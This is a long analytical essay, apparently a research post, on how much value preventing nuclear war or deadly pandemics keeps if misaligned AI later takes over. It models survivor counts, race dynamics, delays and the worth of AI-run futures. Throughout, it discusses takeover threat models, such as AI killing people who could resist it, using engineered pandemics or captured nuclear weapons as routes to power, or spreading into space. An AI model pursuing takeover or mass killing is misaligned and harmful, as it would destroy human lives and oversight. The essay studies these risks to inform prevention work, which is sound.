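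The comparison also assumes that people live only 40 more years if there is no takeover, which fits a future in which transformative AI doesn't arrive for a long time. If AI instead went well and gave everyone 300 good years after year ten, prevention would be worth 310 years per person without a takeover, and a takeover that half survived would keep 160/310, or 0.52, of that value. A share above 1 means that saving someone's life is worth more if the future might bring a cure for ageing, even one supplied by a misaligned AI, not that takeover is a good outcome.

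### When the AI keeps a fixed number of people

The formula assumes that each person saved from the catastrophe adds s survivors on average. This assumption fails if the AI keeps a fixed number of people alive, regardless of how many there are when it takes over. Suppose 8 billion people would be alive at the takeover if the catastrophe were prevented and 7 billion if it weren't, and the AI keeps 4 billion either way. Preventing the catastrophe then lowers each person's chance of surviving the takeover from about 57% to 50%. Of the billion people saved, 500 million survive the takeover, but 500 million others who would have survived it die.

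Prevention therefore adds no survivors. It still gives a billion people ten more years, so it keeps 0.25 of its value, rather than the 0.63 that the formula gives for a 50% chance of survival. If there were a 50% chance that the AI worked this way and a 50% chance that it spared half of whoever was alive, the share of value kept would be (10 + 30 × 0.5 × 0.5)/40 = 0.44.

It isn't clear why an AI would keep a number that large and refuse to go higher. Saving resources or time doesn't seem to be a reason. Greenblatt estimates that a patient AI would lose far less by giving people a whole star in the long run than by the initial delay in building shelters, and the delay wouldn't be much longer for 8 billion people than for 7 billion. An AI that kept people as specimens, for research or for sale, might well want a fixed number, but a few million would probably be enough. The formula gives almost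 0.25 in that case anyway, because hardly anyone survives.

A limit on the number of survivors is more plausible when the takeover damages the environment. If the remaining land and factories could feed only 4 billion people, those saved from the earlier catastrophe would compete with everyone else for food, so prevention would add few survivors even if the AI set no limit itself. The damage would have to starve billions but leave billions alive, and Greenblatt's 2026 critic thinks such middling outcomes are unlikely.

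An AI might instead kill a fixed number of people, such as the soldiers, officials and engineers who could resist it, and spare everyone else. If it would kill 500 million whether or not an earlier catastrophe had killed a billion, preventing that catastrophe would leave a billion more people alive after the takeover. If the survivors then lived ordinary lives, prevention would keep all of its value, even though the takeover killed many of the people it had saved.

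## Whether prevention changes the takeover itself

Premise 2 of the argument is that preventing a nuclear war or pandemic does not change the date, odds or death toll of a takeover by misaligned AI. This can't be exactly true, because a war that killed a billion people would kill some of the people who build AI, ruin some of the industry they depend on, and change how governments treat one another. These effects could make prevention worth more or less than the argument implies.

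### Sorting futures by how they end

A natural approach is to value prevention separately in futures that end in takeover and futures that don't. In the running example, prevention saves 10 billion life-years if a takeover kills everyone ten years later, and 40 billion if no takeover happens. If the chance of takeover is 50%, the average is 25 billion.

This method works only if prevention can't move the world from one group to the other. Quitting smoking moves some people from the group who get lung cancer to the group who don't. A smoker would therefore be wrong to argue that quitting is pointless because it won't have saved him if he gets lung cancer and wasn't needed if he doesn't.

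Suppose the war would raise the chance of takeover from 50% to 55%. There are then three kinds of future:

| Future | Chance | Value of preventing the war |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover with or without the war | 50% | 10 billion life-years |
| No takeover with or without the war | 45% | 40 billion life-years |
| Takeover only if the war happens | 5% | 250 billion life-years |

In the third row, preventing the war lets 8 billion people live 40 more years, a total of 320 billion life-years. If the war happens, 7 billion people live ten more years, a total of 70 billion, so prevention gains 250 billion life-years. Someone who looks only at how the future ends after the war would group this row with the first and credit prevention with only 10 billion.

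The average over all three rows is 35.5 billion life-years. Each further percentage point of takeover risk adds 2.1 billion, so a war that made takeover 12 percentage points more likely would do about as much harm through the added risk as by killing a billion people.

A fourth possible row, in which takeover happens only if people prevent the war, would count heavily against prevention. Premise 2 implies that the third and fourth rows are empty, and that in the first row the war doesn't change the takeover's date or death toll.

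### Whether a war would delay the takeover

One objection to premise 2 is that preventing a war might make an AI takeover happen sooner. Developing advanced AI takes a large economy, specialised industry and fairly stable governments, so a war big enough to damage these might delay AI and any takeover. If the war were prevented, the people who would have survived it would lose those years of delay. This objection is weak, and it matters here only as a doubt about whether the premise is true. It gives no reason to want a war or to stop trying to prevent one.

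In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt raises the idea that nuclear war could prevent an AI takeover, but he considers it unlikely. He thinks a war would leave a great many people alive and most technological progress intact, though it would set the world economy back considerably. Survivors would have to rebuild factories and power stations, but they wouldn't have to rediscover how to train AI. On this view, a war would at most postpone the danger until industry recovered.

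COVID-19 is weak evidence that a global emergency doesn't have to slow AI progress at all. OpenAI published its GPT-3 language model in May 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and progress continued through later lockdowns. A catastrophe a hundred times deadlier would surely disrupt research more, but nobody knows by how much.

In his other replies, Cotton-Barratt expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and more hostile to one another. They would have stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI, and would put less effort into caution or considering a pause. If he is right, the race after the recovery could be faster and more reckless than the one the war interrupted. The takeover might then come somewhat later but be more likely, or come no later at all.

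These replies are judgements, and he doesn't model them. But the objection has no better support. It holds only if a takeover is coming, the war slows AI down instead of speeding it up, the delay lasts, and the extra years are worth living despite the damage the war did to the survivors. A billion people would certainly die whether or not these conditions were met.

The objection also leaves out futures without a takeover. If transformative AI doesn't arrive for a long time, each person killed in the war loses about 40 years of life, and the survivors gain nothing from a delay in AI. If AI would have gone well, the delay is a further loss. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, many from diseases and ageing that aligned superintelligence might be able to treat.

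Finally, people who want more time before advanced AI can try to get it by agreement, without anyone dying. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would reduce the danger of war, though he finds it hard to identify actions that would bring one about. He is warier of temporary pauses because the period afterwards may be more explosive, especially if some states continue AI development in secret. A delay caused by war would probably have the same problem, since it would be temporary and unplanned, and governments that had just fought each other would have strong reasons to hide their work.

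Taken alone, a delay would lower the value of preventing a war in a world where AI later takes over. But the support for a delay is weak, and the likely rush afterwards would tend to raise that value.

### What extra time is worth

How much a delay would help depends partly on what people do with the time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), an early attempt to work this out, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them. Step risks come all at once with a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Delaying superintelligence lowers the step risk by giving researchers longer to make it safe, but it also exposes the world to state risks for longer.

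McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that each year of research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) would lower this by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. For the state risks, he used Toby Ord's estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Natural pandemics add about 1 in 10,000, and natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes together add about the same. The total is 0.32% per century, or about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore lower AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would raise the state risks.

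McAleese thought that if these were the only other risks, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence. But he also counted step risks from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, foreseen or not, add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. One reason not to delay an aligned superintelligence for centuries is that it might help people through those transitions. McAleese preferred to slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

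McAleese's one point a year comes from a year of research, so it doesn't support the idea that a war could help by delaying AI. A war that killed or scattered the researchers would add years without adding much safety. He also lists war among the things that could make AI more dangerous.

McAleese's numbers are also dated. In 2022 he cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041. If it arrives between 2027 and 2029, as some forecasters now expect, research at the pace he assumed would have reduced the risk only to between 43% and 45%.

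Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing counts only people alive now and weighs safety progress against the deaths that occur during a delay. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers first have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. A pause at that point is worth much more than the same pause earlier. A war would delay AI at an arbitrary time, probably too early to benefit from this faster research. Very slow safety progress also makes waiting less worthwhile in Bostrom's model, and research in a ruined economy would probably be slow.

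Bostrom's paper has angered some people who fear AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he endorses its standpoint only as one part of a more complicated view. These disputes are about how long to delay AI by choice, and on all of these views a war would be a much worse way to delay it.

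*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that pauses to learn about safety. The company adds no new capabilities during the pause, but its existing ones still pose a danger, which starts at a rate w per month. Learning lowers this danger by a fraction m each month, so a pause of δ months adds a total exposure of w × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m. If m is 0.1, a 12-month pause adds about seven months' worth of exposure at the starting rate. If the company learns nothing, the pause adds the full 12 months' worth and no safety. A pause is worth taking only when the safety gained exceeds the exposure added, and a company that devotes more of its effort to safety learns faster. By this reasoning, a delay in which safety research also stopped would be close to the worst case.

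A delay may also change who builds advanced AI. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that more time would help society prepare for other challenges, but would probably also give authoritarian countries control over more of the future. A war could shift the balance between countries in either direction, depending on who fought and who recovered first. So even a delay that people used well would not be a clear gain.

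### How a catastrophe could make takeover more likely

The effect on the odds of takeover is better supported than the delay, and it mostly makes prevention more valuable. This is clearer for war than for pandemics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that intense rivalry between the US and China would shorten the time for alignment work, draw money and people away from it, make cooperation on safety harder, and encourage secrecy that leaves the public less informed about the risks. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

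Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a race is fully under way. They note that China has not clearly acted as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. A war is more dangerous for AI safety in this situation than if the two countries were already racing as hard as they could, because it could turn a limited rivalry into an unlimited one.

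War could also prevent an agreement to stop developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that choose whether to pause this work. Pausing is a state's best choice, even selfishly, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold that depends partly on how far ahead or behind the state is. A government that had just fought its rival, or expected to fight it again, would presumably think losing the race much worse than it does now. Its threshold would rise, so some risks that would once have persuaded it to pause no longer would. This extension to wartime is an inference, though a natural one.

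People might also accept more risk from AI if a war or pandemic had made their lives worse. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence is worthwhile for people alive now if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − L/M, where L is the average number of years they have left without it and M is the average if it succeeds. If success would give people 60 years instead of 40, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If a war or pandemic had cut the 40 years to 30, they should accept up to 50%. In a fuller version of the model, doubling the death rate only modestly shortens the best pause.

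Leaders might take bigger risks with AI than their citizens would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks with AI than would be right for humanity as a whole. A leader facing defeat or death in a war would be a good example.

A pandemic would do this less directly, since it needn't set governments against one another unless they blamed each other for it. But a country that had lost many of its workers, doctors and soldiers would have strong reasons to hand their jobs to AI quickly, and a weakened government would find it harder to inspect the companies supplying the AI. McAleese makes a similar point about a poorer world, in which people might be desperate enough to try risky technologies. During COVID-19, regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of identifying the virus. That hurry saved many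 lives, but regulators had decades of experience in testing vaccines and have none with superintelligent AI.

The evidence for all this is mostly arguments and models, along with a few historical comparisons that don't all support the same conclusion. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and tested its own bomb two months after Germany surrendered. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and an arms race followed, even though both countries had just fought in the deadliest war in history.

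Fear can sometimes produce cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a hotline and agreeing to ban most nuclear tests the next year. But the crisis killed very few people, which suggests that governments can learn from a near miss without fighting the war. A catastrophe, perhaps especially an engineered pandemic, might still make some people more cautious about technology, but it seems less likely to make rival governments trust each other.

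Even a small effect on the odds could matter. The nuclear-risk profile implies a yearly risk of about 0.14% for a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from nuclear war is about 0.001 percentage points a year. If a war that killed more than a tenth of humanity made an existential catastrophe from AI 0.7 points more likely, it would add about the same amount of existential risk indirectly, since 0.14% of 0.7 points is about 0.001. This calculation applies only to wars that come before the takeover, and 0.7 points is a break-even figure, since nobody has measured the actual effect.

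### Preventing war in ways that also affect AI

The method of prevention can also change the odds of takeover. Cotton-Barratt expects rapid AI progress to make nuclear war more likely. If one country is about to gain overwhelming power and can't convincingly promise not to use it, its rivals may see attacking first as their best option. Countries may also misjudge each other's strength, because technology that changes quickly is easier to hide. He can't tell whether misaligned AI, permanent tyranny or nuclear war is the biggest danger from AI, but he thinks the world should still give misaligned AI more attention.

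His remedies include better analysis, so that leaders understand their situation, and agreements to share the power that AI brings. Such agreements would reduce both the pressure to race and the risk of war, so they would lower the odds of takeover even if no war was coming. One reader doubted that spreading information would do much, since campaigns to change people's beliefs had negligible effects in pandemics. The reply was that preventing a war depends on a few decision-makers, who may be more receptive than the general public.

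Other ways of preventing war could make takeover more likely. A government might deter an attack by rapidly building up its military AI. Even if that kept the peace, it would speed up the development of powerful systems and put them in charge of weapons. A donor who cares about both dangers should therefore ask how a project would prevent war. If AI later takes over, diplomacy and verified limits on weapons would probably keep more of their value than the standard argument implies, while a successful arms build-up could keep less.

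### Pandemic defences against hostile AI

An AI trying to take over might cause a pandemic or threaten to. Defences that help people avoid infection or recover from it could save lives in that case too, because they protect against a disease no matter who caused it.

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that measures which don't stop an AI takeover in the long run could still reduce the number of people who die in it. If the takeover attempt fails, people saved by defences against nuclear war and pandemics might go on to live full lives. Greenblatt thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since only one of them needs to stand to gain from the deaths. The defences could also make a takeover less likely by closing off a route that the AI needed.

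Even a small reduction in deaths during a takeover could outweigh the benefit of these defences beforehand. Greenblatt's estimates imply that the struggle for power would kill about 1.7 billion people on average (0.85 × 0.25 × 8 billion). If better defences prevented one in fifty of these deaths, and the 34 million people saved all lived another 30 ordinary years, the gain would be about 1 billion life-years. Ending a 0.5% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills a billion people would save 250 million life-years before a takeover in ten years. The one in fifty is only an illustration, since there is no good estimate, and some of those saved would die later of other causes.

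A defence against the takeover itself only has to be ready by the time of the attempt, whereas an ordinary defence loses most of its value if it is ready only shortly before the takeover.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Unlike a natural disease, an AI would choose its methods with the defences in mind. If one route were closed, a capable AI might try another, such as hacking or persuasion, or wait until it was stronger. Rendall and colleagues liken human speculation about a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Pandemic defences might make no difference against an AI like that.

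Pandemic defences look much more useful against weaker AIs, which might be unable to guarantee a win without killing many people. The AIs with the strongest reason to use mass killing may therefore be the ones defences are most likely to stop. It is plausible in general that pandemic defences protect against hostile AI, and this raises their value in takeover worlds, though by how much is very uncertain.

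Some work on nuclear weapons has a similar double benefit. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would push governments to let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them. Keeping those decisions with people would lower the risk of an accidental war and also deny a hostile AI an easy source of power. Persuading leaders never to fire their weapons would greatly reduce the risk of a deliberate war, but it wouldn't help if an AI gained control of the weapons. Smaller arsenals would help in both cases, although they would do little to stop an AI that could take over without nuclear weapons.

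## What the far future is worth after a takeover

Premise 3 is that nothing after the takeover depends on whether anyone prevented the earlier catastrophe. If we count only people alive now, the premise fails when some of them survive the takeover. If we count everyone who may ever live, it can fail even when no human survives, because the AIs might spread through space and last for billions of years. They would exist only if humanity lived long enough to build them.

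This affects only catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its ability to build advanced AI. The survivors of a smaller one would probably still build advanced AI, so in a takeover world misaligned AI would control the far future either way. Even a catastrophe that killed 99% of people might not permanently prevent advanced AI, because it would leave about 80 million survivors, more than the population of the Roman Empire, with modern knowledge of farming and huge leftover supplies.

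The question therefore matters more for the worst engineered pandemics than for nuclear war, which is much less likely to leave nobody alive.

### Two histories

Suppose a pathogen would kill everyone this year, before anyone builds advanced AI. If somebody prevents this, misaligned AI takes over ten years later, kills everyone and spreads into space. Prevention gives 8 billion people ten more years each, or 80 billion life-years.

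If misaligned AI later takes over, the long-term value of preventing extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic includes the value of the AI's future, minus the value of what would have happened if humans had died out. The original argument implicitly assumes that both are zero. To compare the views below, let 1 be the value of a future in which people build aligned AI and spread into space, 0 the value of a universe with no life in it, and m the value of the misaligned AI's future on this scale.

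### AI successors with good lives

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a future run by people to one run by misaligned AIs. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it, so they care whether the AIs are conscious and live well, not whether the AIs share human goals.

Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness probably evolved more than once. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might get conscious satisfaction from making them, as people do from buying expensive watches. AIs that learn from human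 writing will probably also pick up human moral concepts.

He also thinks a human-run future would be easy to match in value, because few people are utilitarians and most would rather keep nature wild than fill the land with as many happy beings as possible.

Barnett compares an AI civilisation with a human one. But if misaligned AI will later take over, the decision whether to prevent an extinction-level pandemic may be a choice between an AI civilisation and no civilisation. Someone can think aligning AI is enormously important and still think a misaligned AI civilisation is better than nothing.

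In a 2018 essay, later analysed in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Paul Christiano guessed that misaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He said more thought might move this estimate to zero or above 90%. He also agreed with a reader who suggested that even a universe full of paperclips was better than extinction.

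Christiano warns against confusing an AI that has a good life with an AI that wants good things. In the long run, what it wants matters far more, because that determines how it uses all the other stars. He thinks comparing AIs with our children makes people too hopeful, and that comparing them with companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

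His 25% estimate is probably too high for a world where AI has taken over. It covers misaligned AI in general, and one of his main examples of a good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation, by much the same process that produced us. A takeover would also be evidence that the AI's aims were bad.

### A future worth about nothing

If misaligned AIs don't care about creating good lives, they may create very few. In the discussion of Barnett's argument, a commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, argued that most of the value in the far future will come from someone trying to produce it. A computer designed to run wonderful experiences could produce far more well-being than one whose experiences are a by-product of its work. He also expects AIs trained by current methods to want certain outcomes in the world rather than good experiences for themselves.

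Another commenter illustrated the point with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs human values equally gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million gives yours an average weight of 1/1,000,000, so its future is worth a thousandth as much to you as the aligned AI's.

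Barnett replied that the next generation of humans will also have different values, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. The commenter answered that he shares much more background with future humans than with AIs. This seems right, but the model probably exaggerates the gap, because AIs trained on human writing won't have values drawn at random.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures are great, and that even a rich and peaceful civilisation could fail to reach one. If this is right, misaligned AIs are very unlikely to produce a great future by accident. In that case m is close to zero, and preventing extinction ten years before a takeover is worth little more than the ten years.

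### A future worse than nothing

The AI's future could also contain enormous suffering. Pain probably evolved because it was a simple way to control behaviour, and biologists have good reason to think all vertebrates feel it. An AI that needed billions of robots or software workers might give them something like pain for the same reason. Humans evolved to feel empathy because they depended on one another, but an AI with no rivals wouldn't depend on anyone in that way, so it might not care how much its workers suffered.

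Intelligent workers might not need pain, since they could foresee the results of their actions, though fear and stress might still be useful. A reader of Forethought's work on the long-term future also doubted that huge numbers of beings would have lives worse than death, because those beings could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that one party creates to threaten another. But an AI that needed its workers would have good reason to stop them from killing themselves, so this argument is only somewhat reassuring.

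m could be negative even if suffering is unlikely. If the AI's future had a 90% chance of being worth nothing and a 10% chance of being as bad as an aligned future would be good, m would be −0.1.

### Other civilisations

A misaligned AI could also do harm by taking space that others would have used better. Maxime Riché, who has studied what alien civilisations imply for work on the long-term future, argues that if humanity never spreads into space, others may settle most of the places it would have reached. He reaches a figure of about 75% by multiplying two estimates:

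- Other civilisations would eventually use 84% of the resources that humanity would have used.
- They would produce 90% as much value from each unit of resources.

On this view, preventing human extinction has a quarter of the long-term value it would have in an otherwise empty universe.

The argument has a harsher result in worlds where misaligned AI later takes over, because saving humanity can then do net harm. Suppose a civilisation that spreads into space has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and that its future is worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if misaligned AI takes over. In an otherwise empty universe, saving humanity is worth 0.5 on average. If others would fill the space humanity left, their future is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Saving humanity then gains 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 if humanity aligns its AI, but loses 0.375 if misaligned AI takes over. The average is 0.125, a quarter of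 the value in an empty universe.

The same reasoning makes it valuable to keep misaligned AI from spreading beyond Earth. If the universe is otherwise empty and the AI's future is worth nothing, confining it has no long-term value. If other civilisations could settle space instead, confining it preserves a value of 0.375. Riché thinks such work may deserve as much attention as some existing work on AI safety. He also points out that it is easier for an AI to destroy humanity than to destroy it and survive, because without people the AI needs machines to maintain its power supply. The first AI able to kill everyone might therefore die out too, leaving space to other civilisations.

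A reader asked why, on this view, people shouldn't release a misaligned AI, since that resembles letting another civilisation take over. Riché answered that we should think of other civilisations as drawn from the same pool as humanity, because they too have a chance of aligning their AI with good values, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed.

His 84% depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory on which people should treat their own choices as evidence about what others exactly like them will choose. A universe crowded with civilisations probably contains more exact copies of us, so crowded universes count for more in the decision. Someone who counts only what their own choice causes has no such reason to favour them. Nobody has yet detected another civilisation, and the argument fails if none can reach our part of the universe.

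The 90% figure is even less certain. Riché calls it speculative, and his rough 80% range for the value other civilisations would produce runs from a quarter of ours to twice ours. At the low end, with the 84% unchanged, preventing extinction would lose 21% of its long-term value. At the high end, other civilisations would do so much better than ours that saving humanity would have negative long-term value, even without knowing whether a takeover was coming. This range is much too wide to justify confidence in the 75%.

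People who value humanity for its own sake can reject the argument without disputing any of the numbers. Barnett describes a view he calls human species preservationism, on which the survival of the human species matters beyond the welfare of its members. He rejects it as speciesist, but many people seem to hold something like it. On this view, aliens would not make up for human extinction, however happy they were. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing human extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, then preventing an earlier extinction keeps up to three quarters of its value, depending on how much the survival of a powerless humanity is worth.

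### Intelligent life on Earth a second time

A replacement for humanity could also evolve on Earth. If a pathogen killed every human but spared other species, chimpanzees or more distant relatives might eventually develop a civilisation. The planet should stay habitable for perhaps another 600 million years, and humans appeared about 65 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A wait of 65 million years would take up less than 1% of the ten billion years over which a civilisation might expand.

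One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used made-up numbers to show how the chance of intelligent life evolving again affects the comparison between extinction risks. Suppose that this century there is a 1% chance of extinction from a pathogen and a 0.01% chance of extinction from an asteroid 15 kilometres wide, which would also kill most large land animals. Judged by the chance of extinction alone, the pathogen is 100 times as important. If intelligent life has a 30% chance of evolving again after the pathogen and a 5% chance after the asteroid, the chances that Earth permanently loses intelligent life are 0.7% and 0.0095%, which makes the pathogen about 74 times as important.

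A severe nuclear winter would also kill many other species, so it would probably leave a worse chance of recovery than a pathogen would. The catastrophes most likely to kill every human may therefore leave the best chance for another species to replace us.

A misaligned AI that kept control of Earth would probably remove that chance. Suppose a new species has a 30% chance of evolving and, like humans in the example above, a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing, the new species' expected future is worth 0.15, and preventing a human-only extinction before a takeover loses that 0.15. If Christiano's 25% is right for both species' misaligned AIs, the new species' expected future is worth 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.19, and prevention gains about 0.06 (0.25 − 0.19).

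These figures are very uncertain. Earth has produced a technological civilisation only once in more than four billion years, and a new one might destroy itself before building AI. It might also do less with the future than humans would, or value things we wouldn't.

### Futures that are partly good

Much of the thinking about existential risk treats the far future as all or nothing. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise the principle, arguing that it depends on the assumption, which they call Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good.

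In one example, governments could end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming an authoritarian world government that would make the whole future 5% worse. Under Maxipok, they should form it. But accepting the risk would preserve 99% of the future's value in expectation, compared with 95% under the world government.

They consider three defences of Dichotomy, each of which would have a different effect on the value of prevention in a takeover world.

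- Any civilisation that survives might converge on a nearly ideal form. If this included AI civilisations, m would be close to 1 and prevention would keep almost all its long-term value. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. A misaligned AI could do the same.
- Value might have a low upper limit, so that a hundred billion people living wonderful lives would be nearly as good as the best possible universe. An AI that left people one solar system could then allow a nearly ideal future. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as many tortured beings is much worse. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance that someone fills them all with suffering could then make humanity's survival bad on average.
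- The best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. In that case m is close to zero unless the AI deliberately aims at the best.

Forethought is agnostic about the last of these, but thinks that even if it is true, Dichotomy fails because different groups may divide up space. One group might use its stars extremely well while another wastes its own, and the future's value would then be proportional to the first group's share of the stars.

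After a takeover, a misaligned AI could still leave some resources to people. If it left them only a trillionth of 10²² star systems, they would have ten billion systems. That would be only a trillionth of the value of an aligned future, but it could support vastly more people than have ever lived. Preventing extinction before such a takeover would therefore keep almost none of the long-term value it would have had with an aligned AI, but it would still achieve more than almost anything else a donor could do. People who care about the far future can be misled if they look only at the fraction of value that remains.

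The share of its long-term value that prevention keeps is also higher if human-run futures would be only partly good. If human-run futures were on average a fifth as good as the best possible future, and AI-run futures a twentieth as good, prevention before a takeover would keep a quarter of its long-term value (0.05/0.2 = 0.25).

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, stresses that its criticism doesn't make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. In its forum discussion, one commenter objected that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, and that it could be supported by a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. A takeover fits this description well, but a future worth even 5% of an aligned one is worth far more than nothing.

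Another commenter thought that if a vast number of groups divided up space, the average outcome would be similar across futures, so avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. But this assumes many groups with varied values. If one misaligned AI took everything, there would be no other groups to improve the average.

MacAskill and Assadi also discuss the view that only extinction has permanent effects, and that even a world dictatorship eventually fades. If this were true, most existing arguments against work on pandemics in a takeover world would be backwards. An AI that killed every human would still continue a civilisation that humans started, so its takeover would matter little in the long run, while an extinction-level pandemic would matter enormously. MacAskill and Assadi reject the view because AIs can copy themselves exactly, keep backups and enforce the same rules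 indefinitely, which makes a takeover unusually likely to have permanent effects.

### When prevention has negative long-term value

The table gives the long-term value of preventing human extinction if misaligned AI will later take over. The last column uses Riché's 75% figure for other civilisations filling the space. It assumes that they have a 50% chance of aligning their own AI, and that their misaligned AIs are as good or bad as ours. Their future is then worth 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5m), so prevention gains m minus that amount. Neither column includes the chance of intelligent life evolving again on Earth.

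| Value of the misaligned AI's future (m) | Otherwise empty universe | Other civilisations fill the space |
|---|---|---|
| As good as an aligned future (1) | +1 | +0.25 |
| Christiano's guess (0.25) | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| Worth nothing (0) | 0 | −0.38 |
| Slightly bad (−0.1) | −0.1 | −0.44 |

For prevention to have positive long-term value, m has to exceed 0.6 if other civilisations would fill the space, but only zero if the universe is otherwise empty. Whether such civilisations exist may therefore matter as much as whether AIs have good lives.

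A negative number in the table is a poor reason to let people die. It applies only if the takeover is certain, and even then people could avoid the same loss without killing anyone by keeping the AI from spreading. The number also depends on guesses about alien civilisations and the inner lives of machines. If those guesses are wrong, the true value could easily be positive, while the deaths of 8 billion people would be certain.

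The present-generation value is the same in every row because it depends only on what happens to people alive now. If a fatal takeover comes in ten years, preventing the pathogen saves 80 billion life-years whether the AIs later fill the galaxy with joy, paperclips or misery.

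## How much the argument counts when the future is unknown

Nobody who decides today whether to fund work against nuclear war knows whether misaligned AI will take over. The decision has to weigh both possibilities. Let p be the probability of a takeover, r the share of value kept if it comes, and V the value of prevention if it doesn't. Prevention is worth V with probability 1 − p and rV with probability p, so its expected value is

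(1 − p)V + prV = V × [1 − p(1 − r)].

The expression in square brackets is the share of prevention's ordinary value that remains when the future is unknown. The table gives this share for four values of r, assuming a takeover in ten years.

| Share kept if a takeover comes (r) | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: a takeover removes all the value | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.06: lasting protection, nobody survives | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
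| 0.25: the standing example, nobody survives | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.63: the standing example, half survive | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Prevention loses at least nine tenths of its value only if p, the probability of a takeover, is at least 90% and r is at most 0.1. In the running example, a quarter of the value remains even if a takeover is certain.

The share of value kept falls linearly as p rises, so only a person's average estimate of p matters. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 90% can use 50%. Several possible takeover dates can be included by subtracting p(1 − r) for each. With a 20% chance of a fatal takeover in ten years and a 10% chance of one in thirty years, the standing example keeps 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.83 of its value.

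The formula holds V fixed and assumes that the catastrophe wouldn't change p. If a war would make takeover more likely, the formula undervalues preventing it.

### Published estimates of the probability

Very few published figures are estimates of p itself. Most concern extinction, "disempowerment" or some kind of catastrophe, often with no date.

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers gave a median 10% and mean 18.3% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of invited researchers replied,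 and the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

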